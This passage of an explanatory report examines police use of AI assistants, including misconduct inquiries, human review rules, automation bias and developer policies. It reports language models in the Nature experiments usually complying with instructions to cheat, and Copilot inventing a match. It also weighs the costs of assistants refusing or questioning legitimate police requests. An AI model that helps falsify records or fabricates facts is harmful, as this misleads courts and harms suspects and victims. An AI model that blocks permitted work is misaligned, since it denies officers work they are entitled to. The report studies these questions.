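In a separate case, Derbyshire police referred a second detective to the IOPC on 23 June, and the investigation began in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). The IOPC (2026) is examining whether the detective used Copilot to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and whether they entered sensitive case data. It is treating the matter as possible gross misconduct and has announced no findings.

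HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the allegation concerns decision logs, in which detectives record their reasons for each step of an investigation. Defence lawyers may examine these logs. The logs are useful because they contain the detective's actual reasons. A language model can easily write better ones, and a lawyer checking such a log for tunnel vision would find a balanced argument that nobody made at the time.

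Officers may also break the rules without meaning to. Derbyshire authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, but told officers not to enter any operational, sensitive or personal data. Officers probably couldn't summarise much of a case file under that condition. In October 2026 the IOPC wrote to warn police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct unknowingly, and face dismissal, if forces didn't have clear AI policies and explain them properly.

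### Delegating a lie to a machine

Officers could always write false statements themselves, but experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, give two reasons to think AI makes this easier. People may be more willing to ask a machine for something dishonest than to do it themselves, and a machine may be more likely than a person to comply.

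Most of the experiments used a game in which participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Among those who set a goal, only 12–16% were honest.

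Giving an AI a goal lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. In police work, an officer who would never type "add that she has nightmares" might ask an assistant to make a statement "as strong as possible", accept a draft that mentions nightmares, and feel that the software had made the choice.

The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3) to carry out. People didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans. But when told to be completely dishonest, most of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money, while the models usually complied.

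Warnings to the models reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a specific ban on cheating in the task, placed in the user's message. General appeals to ethics were less effective. A dishonest officer won't add a ban on dishonesty to a request, so police software would have to insert it automatically.

A model might refuse to write a false statement in a rape case more often than it refuses to misreport a die roll, because the false statement is far more serious. Newer models may also refuse more often. But the model in the game was given the true results, so the dishonesty was obvious. A model that drafts a victim's statement from an officer's notes cannot check those notes against what she told the officer.

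### Where developers say obedience stops

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer, and follow even unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. The operator here is the business that builds the product, not the police. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. Claude should also give users, such as police officers, somewhat less latitude than operators.

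Anthropic also sets limits that apply to everybody. Claude should not deceive or harm third parties for the people instructing it, which would cover a suspect or a court. It may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should do so openly rather than hand over deliberately poor work. The constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Falsifying a witness statement isn't on that list, so whether Claude refuses depends on its judgement in the particular case.

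OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. Under the Spec, models should refuse to help with clearly illegal acts. If a user's plan merely seems mistaken, the model should raise its concerns and leave the decision to the user. Models also shouldn't be sycophantic, and the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how someone phrases the question.

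By these standards, Copilot's invented match was an ordinary failure, since neither company wants its models to make things up. The warehouse detective's request is harder to judge because it was for a summary of one side, which lawyers and investigators legitimately ask for every day. A model that follows the published rules should provide the summary and might add that the file contains other suspects. Neither company's rules allow a model to fulfill an openly dishonest request, such as one to invent a symptom for a victim. But if the request is to make her statement clearer and more powerful, the model can't tell whether it breaks the rules without comparing the draft with her own words.

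These documents describe the companies' aims. The *Nature* experiments show that models could fall well short of such aims, although both companies have revised their rules and models since those tests. A police product also contains instructions from the firm that built it, and the force may never have seen them. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models, but not every specialised model it might supply to a government.

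Under the professional standards for England and Wales, police officers must follow only lawful orders and challenge or report colleagues who behave improperly. If a detective asked a junior colleague to embellish a statement, the colleague would have a duty to tell somebody. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't think the model's judgement is good enough yet. That is a sensible precaution, since a false accusation by software could end a career. But it leaves a gap, because a detective who gets a refusal can close the window and try different wording, and nobody else will know unless the force has arranged to find out.

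### Should an assistant second-guess an officer?

There are good reasons for an assistant to do as an officer asks. The officer, unlike the software, is legally accountable for the investigation, and few people would want a software company in California to decide which British suspects the police may investigate. Officers also usually know things that aren't in the prompt, and much lawful police work looks improper out of context. An undercover officer who poses as a child online needs convincing lies, and a detective preparing for an interview may want the strongest version of a theory they don't believe.

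There are also good reasons for an AI assistant to object to some instructions. Police work used to involve typists, junior officers and interpreters, any of whom might have questioned a bad instruction. When one person does all of that work with an assistant that never objects, those chances to stop a bad instruction are lost.

How much an assistant that questions requests would obstruct police work depends on what it does when it has doubts. In a hypothetical month, a force's officers make 10,000 requests, of which 20 are improper. The assistant queries 16 of the improper requests (80%) and about 200 of the proper ones (2%). If an officer takes five minutes to answer each query, the queries about proper requests take about 17 hours in total. If the assistant instead refuses those requests, and officers spend 40 minutes writing each document by hand, the work takes about 133 hours. A refusal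 during an urgent search for a missing child could also endanger the child.

Even in the milder version, only 16 of the 216 queries, or 7%, concern an improper request, so officers will learn that the queries are nearly always unwarranted and may start clicking past them. A dishonest officer can give a false answer. The query would mostly help honest officers who had drifted into something they shouldn't do.

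The best compromise is probably to give the officer much more control over what to investigate than over the facts in a draft. The assistant should follow the officer's choice of what to investigate, perhaps while mentioning what that choice leaves out. But if a draft contains a claim that isn't in the witness's recording, the assistant should mark it as unsupported no matter who asked for it. The software can do this without judging anybody's motives, but it needs access to the original recording, since it can't make the comparison from an officer's notes.

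### The duty to look in both directions

In England and Wales, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances of the case.

An instruction to an AI system is usually much narrower. The warehouse detective asked about the owner, and the assistant answered. The detective still has a duty to follow up the sacked employee and the faulty wiring, and can't pass that duty to the software or satisfy it by pointing to a thorough answer about the owner. The more closely the assistant follows its instructions, the more the investigation depends on the detective to think of other possibilities.

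The code didn't apply to the West Midlands case, which concerned event safety rather than a criminal charge, but the case shows how police can neglect inquiries that might contradict their theory. The force asked the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters, but Cooke found no sign that it had asked police in other countries where the club had played more recently. The force also recommended the ban before consulting representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community, who might have challenged its view of the fans. If officers had asked an AI assistant what might be wrong with their theory, it could have suggested contacting those other police forces and consulting the representatives first.

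A police force could set up the software so that whenever an officer asks for the evidence against someone, the assistant also lists the facts that don't fit and any other explanations in the file. That would be better than relying on officers to remember to ask.

Some investigators would object that a language model can generate endless alternative explanations. If it lists 12 and the detective pursues two, a defence lawyer can ask about the other ten, which gives forces a reason not to ask the model for alternatives. But the detective only has to pursue the reasonable ones, and the decision log is the place to explain briefly why the others weren't reasonable. The detective has to write that explanation personally, or it will have the same problem as the logs in the Derbyshire allegation.

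### A second reviewer, the defence and the log

A second reviewer is most useful against invented facts, provided that the reviewer checks the source. The most senior level of the force approved the West Midlands report, and an advisory group then considered it, but nobody corrected the fixture, which one person with a fixture list could have done. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors either.

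A wrong theory is harder for a second reviewer to catch, particularly if the first officer explains it before handing over the file. In the warehouse case, a colleague who read the statements before hearing about the owner's debts would have a better chance of noticing the employee. A second AI model could do some of this cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and a leading question could mislead it just as easily. To detect deliberate dishonesty, a reviewer needs to check the recording or speak to the witness, because a competent fabrication will look genuine on paper.

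Unlike police reviewers, the defence has a strong motive to find the mistake. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused. A chatbot prompt to make a complainant sound more frightened would surely qualify. Thorne says a defence lawyer might want to know whether the police used AI, what they gave it, what it produced, whether anybody checked each claim against the original evidence, and what they changed. He also warns that asking the model to explain its output afterwards doesn't help much, since it may simply generate a plausible explanation.

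Access for the defence has limits. It usually comes after a charge, when the suspect may already have spent months in custody, and many defendants plead guilty before their lawyers have seen much. Lawyers also can't ask for a prompt they don't know exists. Some people affected by police AI never become defendants. The Maccabi supporters had no right to see the intelligence about them, and no lawyer reviewing it on their behalf.

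All of this depends on keeping a record, because nobody can reliably recreate a deleted exchange or a discarded report draft. The South Yorkshire prototype's log of questions, answers and model versions is a good starting point. A log should also keep the documents the officer supplied and every rejected answer, or the detective who asked five times would appear to have asked once. The officer who wrote the prompts shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

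With such a log, West Midlands Police could have searched for "West Ham" on the day an MP first asked and found the answer within minutes. In Derbyshire, investigators could compare the detective's instructions with the statements that reached prosecutors. The log could also clear an officer whose prompts were innocent.

The 1996 Act's code already requires police to keep material that may be relevant to an investigation. After a conviction, they must keep it at least until the offender leaves custody, or for at least six months if there was no custodial sentence. Forces could keep AI logs for the same periods. The logs would need tight security because they would contain much sensitive information about victims.

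Logs don't help if an officer uses a chatbot on a personal phone. Harsh enforcement could make that more common, because officers who fear dismissal for an honest mistake have a reason to avoid the monitored system. An approved assistant that officers are allowed to use on real case files, with clear rules and a complete record, would give them less reason to use unapproved tools. It would also make unapproved use easier to spot, since a document with no matching entry in the log would stand out.

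## Rules for human review and tests of whether review works

A log lets someone find out later what an officer and an AI did. Most rules on police AI try to stop errors sooner by making a person responsible for checking the output. Some require only a signature, while others require a saved draft, independent evidence or a second reviewer.

### Principles and pauses in England and Wales

England and Wales have no law specifically about police use of AI, as Statewatch's *England and Wales* points out. Forces follow national principles instead. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) says that everyone who develops or uses police AI must give "due regard" to its principles. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and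 robust, but these principles are too general to show a constable how to check a face match.

The National Police Chiefs' Council has also promised, in *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly*, that trained officers will "make the final decisions" in matters such as domestic abuse. But an officer can make the final decision without checking anything. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) gives more practical advice but introduces no new obligations.

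PoliceAI, the new national centre, can test tools and advise forces, but *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a government factsheet, leaves the choice of tools to each chief officer. PoliceAI will also publish a register of the tools in use, with the risks of each and what the force has done about them. Statewatch warns that the register may be incomplete, because forces will probably be able to withhold the kinds of information they can already withhold from freedom of information requests.

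In June 2026, the head of PoliceAI, Alex Murray, told forces to pause the use of AI for court statements and some other criminal justice work. This was PoliceAI's firmest instruction so far. His unit had found forces using commercially available AI to turn police documents into court files, according to Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026). Murray still supports using AI to search CCTV footage. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that he wants accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt" for criminal justice work.

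That standard is hard to apply without saying what has to be accurate. If each witness statement contains 40 facts, and an AI gets each fact right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of its statements will contain at least one error.

Murray also said that all forces had a good policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces. Rachel Watson, who heads the police watchdog, sounded less sure in October, when she said it would be concerning if some forces didn't yet have an AI policy, according to Luck in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*.

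The national Copilot course that the College of Policing and PoliceAI released in August has the slogan "Use. Check. Own." Users should consider the source, sense and impact of what Copilot writes before they rely on it. Considering the source takes the most work. Thorne argues that reading an output and deciding it looks reasonable is not the same safeguard as comparing it with the underlying evidence. An officer who only decided that the output looked reasonable could honestly believe they had followed the slogan.

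London Assembly member Marina Ahmad credits the Metropolitan Police with substantial internal rules on AI, but LBC quotes her as saying that a force can "revise, widen or relax" a rule it writes for itself. She wants legislation and an independent regulator.

### What the EU, two American states and two prosecutors require

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. It also explicitly requires them to be aware of automation bias. For biometric identification, such as a face search, police may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

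Most of this doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for police uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's limits on live facial recognition in public places have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone. From December 2027, the ban on decisions based only on a match will also cover searches of recorded images. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) notes critics'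 view that the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict.

In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports. According to Ferguson's article on FlaglerLive, the law requires every AI-assisted report to disclose the use of AI. The force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage went into the draft. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Utah requires disclosure and the officer's certification that they checked the report for accuracy, but it doesn't require the force to save the draft. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* named only these two states as having such laws.

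Prosecutors in King County, Washington, don't accept AI-assisted police narratives, even with a signature or disclosure. In late November, Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about how to disclose AI use in written narratives.

The table leaves out King County because of its outright refusal. A dash means that the rule isn't known to make that demand.

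| Rule | Signature | Disclosure | Saved draft or log | Independent evidence | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK police chiefs' covenant | – | General transparency | – | – | – |
| National Copilot course | – | – | – | Consider the source | – |
| EU AI Act, on biometric identification | – | In the police file | Log | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| California | Yes | Yes | Both | – | – |
| Utah | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
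| Maricopa County prosecutors | – | Yes | – | – | – |

### What each requirement can catch

An officer's signature on a report establishes who is responsible for it. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told an October 2026 conference, "The software does not testify." Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports that he cited a Chicago case in which a federal judge questioned immigration agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. The threat of being discredited in court gives officers a reason to read AI drafts carefully, but they can still miss plausible errors.

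The next reader can learn from a disclosure that AI was involved, but not which sentences to doubt. The court commissioner couldn't tell from the notice on the Arizona trooper's report how much the AI had written, and better wording from the county's prosecutors probably wouldn't have solved his problem.

The draft that California law requires police to save would have helped the commissioner more, though perhaps not enough. If the software worked from an officer's dictated account, he would also need the recording of that dictation. The law doesn't require anyone to compare the saved draft with the signed report.

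A second reviewer helps only if they judge separately, as the EU Act requires. In the face-matching experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, volunteers who saw a "same person" label accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones. If two such people had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, the share of false matches accepted would fall to about 6%, but the share of true matches accepted would also fall, to 52%. In practice, a face that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other, so more than 6% of false matches would get through.

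Of these requirements, only independent evidence could have helped Nick in Jacksonville, whose face the software matched correctly. Rules on AI-written reports rarely mention such evidence, although an officer could often find it in the footage.

### A human in the loop in name only

PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind several of the British findings above, has given the most complete account of how these rules work in England and Wales. Its researchers mapped 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system. Northumbria University, which leads the project, counts 27 in live use and about 34 in trials or pilots. Statewatch counts 27 in trials and lists more than a dozen others as experiments or unknown, so the two probably label the tools differently. About 40% of the tools use generative AI for at least one task.

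The project's report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with people in policing, prosecution, government, oversight bodies and technology companies. Its most important finding for human review is that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives false assurance. The interviews are good evidence that people who work with these tools see the problem, but they can't show how many errors reviewers miss because nobody counted them.

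Part of the problem is that "human in the loop" is vague. At the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe, a participant asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?" The phrase covers both an experienced detective who reads the original statements and a new constable who clicks "approve" at the end of a shift.

The project also warns that people may stop checking a tool that is nearly perfect and so miss its rare errors. In an invented example, a force replaces a tool that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time, and its officers become less careful.

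| Per 1,000 outputs | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors that officers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 1 |
| Errors not caught | 40 | 9 |

The new tool makes a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors fall only from 40 to 9. If officers had stayed as careful as before, they would have missed only 4. The force is still much better off with the new tool, so the warning isn't a reason to prefer a worse one.

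A smaller improvement could make things worse, however. If accuracy rose only to 95% and officers still became so careless that they caught just 10% of the errors, 45 would get through instead of 40. The force could also lose the benefit by using the tool more. If it used the 99% accurate tool five times as often, 45 errors would get past officers, compared with 40 before.

Officers might stop checking because they would rarely find an error. With the new tool, someone who reviews ten outputs a week and catches 10% of the errors would find one about every two years. Similarly, Atstupenas expects an officer to check the first few AI-written reports against notes and recordings, but to grow less careful after dozens of accurate drafts.

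There is less direct evidence. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had people check an AI's suggestions in an experiment unrelated to policing. The accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how well people did later. This is some evidence against the warning, but seeing accurate suggestions early in an experiment is very different from seeing good drafts for two years.

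### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to keep a reviewer thinking is to hide the AI's answer until they have formed their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments, the second preregistered. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system. Some saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgement, and others saw it after.

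In the first experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave participants two cases where the AI's assessment matched the testimony and one where it didn't. Across the experiments, wrong AI support made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

This evidence is useful because the participants read testimony and decided whether somebody committed the crime, much as an investigator does. But they weren't police officers on a case, and a single wrong assessment in the first experiment can't show how a reviewer handles occasional errors over months of work.

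Judging first may also lower team accuracy. Suppose it makes the invented officer from the team accuracy example more attached to their own view, so that they accept 90% of the AI's right advice instead of 95%, and 45% of its wrong advice instead of 70%. In 1,000 decisions, the officer stops 25 more of the AI's errors but overrules 45 more of its right answers, and team accuracy drops from 88.5% to 86.5%. A force might gladly accept this trade-off for arrests, where a wrong "yes" can put someone in jail, but not for sorting routine paperwork.

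The method suits some police tools much better than others. A face examiner can easily compare two photographs before seeing the software's score, and an officer can record their recollection before opening a draft report. But a detective who reads 300 statements first no longer needs a summary of them. The detective could instead read ten at random, then check whether the summary represents them fairly.

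### Reasons, corrections and scores

Asking reviewers to give a reason is quicker than asking them for a complete independent judgement. Renée Richardson Gosline's research group found that people anchor to AI recommendations 60–80% of the time and that their own accounts don't show it, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026). When the researchers asked people to state their own rationale before acting, they behaved differently and barely slowed down.

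That is promising, but the summary of the work includes nothing about police or about whether people became more accurate. Someone who has to write a reason may reject more of the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. A reason is also of little use if a chatbot writes it. One of the Derbyshire detectives is alleged to have done something close to this with decision logs.

When Beck and colleagues required participants to type a corrected value each time they flagged an error, participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Police software can easily have the same flaw. An officer who can accept a draft with one click but must fill in a form to reject it will accept it when tired. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that PoliceAI's design standards include deliberate friction to make officers engage with an output. Beck's result suggests that accepting an output should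 take at least as much effort as correcting it.

Bonus payments made no meaningful difference in the same experiment. People's attitudes to AI mattered most, with sceptics detecting errors more reliably and being more accurate overall. But in the face-matching experiment described earlier, people who trusted the system improved more, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. Both results can be right, because scepticism helps when the AI makes many errors, while trust helps when it is right 95% of the time, as it was in the face-matching test. A force that appointed only sceptics as reviewers could therefore lose accuracy with a very good tool.

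No experiment covered here directly tests hiding an AI's confidence scores from police reviewers, but there is some indirect evidence. The order of the candidates affected working fingerprint examiners, but changing the scores had no such effect. Adding a similarity score also made no significant difference when members of the public matched faces. Hiding the scores while leaving the list in ranked order would therefore probably achieve little.

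### Training reviewers and testing them

Training is the most common remedy and one of the least tested. In Skitka's flight simulator, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. An officer who takes the ten-minute Copilot course might likewise get better at spotting invented facts but not missing ones. The College could test this by giving officers documents with known errors before and after the course.

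The same exercise could measure how well reviewers perform in ordinary work. Airport software already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. Axon does a crude version of this by planting absurdities in police reports.

Such a test needs many errors to judge individual officers fairly. An officer who misses five out of ten could have a true miss rate between about 19% and 81%, too wide a range to justify discipline or praise. If a force's officers together miss 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. The force could use this pooled result to compare two versions of its software, or to see whether checking gets worse over a year.

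Ogbonna and colleagues also recommend that officers periodically do a task without AI to keep their skills. Forces could score that work to get a baseline for judging officers who use AI.

Almost none of this evidence comes from serving officers reviewing police work. Fingerprint examiners are the main exception, along with the 12 retired Dutch officers who gained nothing measurable from explanations. The experiments on judging first, giving reasons, typing corrections, bonuses and training all tested other people. Officers probably share the same mental habits, but their colleagues, targets and court appearances could make the effects larger or smaller.

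### The argument about cognitive surrender

Some lawyers think the problem starts before human review. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) applies two ideas to police AI. Agnotology is the study of how ignorance arises and persists. Cognitive surrender means letting a machine's answer replace one's own reasoning rather than aid it.

Vagle begins with the case of Angela Lipps. He writes that an investigation before her arrest would easily have shown that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, but reliance on an "oracular computer program" replaced that slow and expensive work. An AI system has no agency and can't answer for the result, so he calls for ways to hold police accountable.

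Cognitive surrender goes further than automation bias as researchers usually measure it, in laboratory tasks where the contrary evidence is on the screen and the participant overlooks it. The contrary evidence in Fargo was in bank records that investigators hadn't obtained, and a rule requiring someone to review the match wouldn't have produced those records.

But "surrender" describes a state of mind, which is hard to prove and may be the wrong explanation. The Fargo detectives also misunderstood which photograph another force had searched, and a detective can make that kind of mistake without deferring to a computer. Detectives arrested the wrong people on weak evidence long before they had AI.

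A court could require every warrant application that relies on an AI match to state which image the police searched, what evidence apart from the person's face connects them to the crime, and what evidence points away from them. A judge can check whether those three answers are there without having to settle what the detective was thinking. Dishonest or careless officers could still leave something out, but the omission would then be in a signed document.

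### Which uses people would accept

Review can make a tool safer only if people accept its purpose. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to discuss 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. A medium rating meant that police should use AI in that way only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The table shows how many groups chose each rating for six of the uses.

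| Use | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying, analysing or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting reoffending | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The paper says participants rejected three uses outright, but predicting reoffending was the only one every group called unacceptable. Participants were broadly open to the rest, though they doubted AI would bring much improvement. They kept asking whether a tool works and whether it would benefit everyone.

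Thirty participants are too few to represent the public. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities, so most participants already worked on the subject. All the groups discussed the uses in the same order, so fatigue or earlier discussions may have affected the later ratings.

Even so, the ratings suggest that acceptance of live facial recognition depends on rigorous checks, which police forces would have to show they can carry out. The groups that rejected the use of AI to predict reoffending objected to the idea itself, so a more careful reviewer wouldn't have changed their minds.
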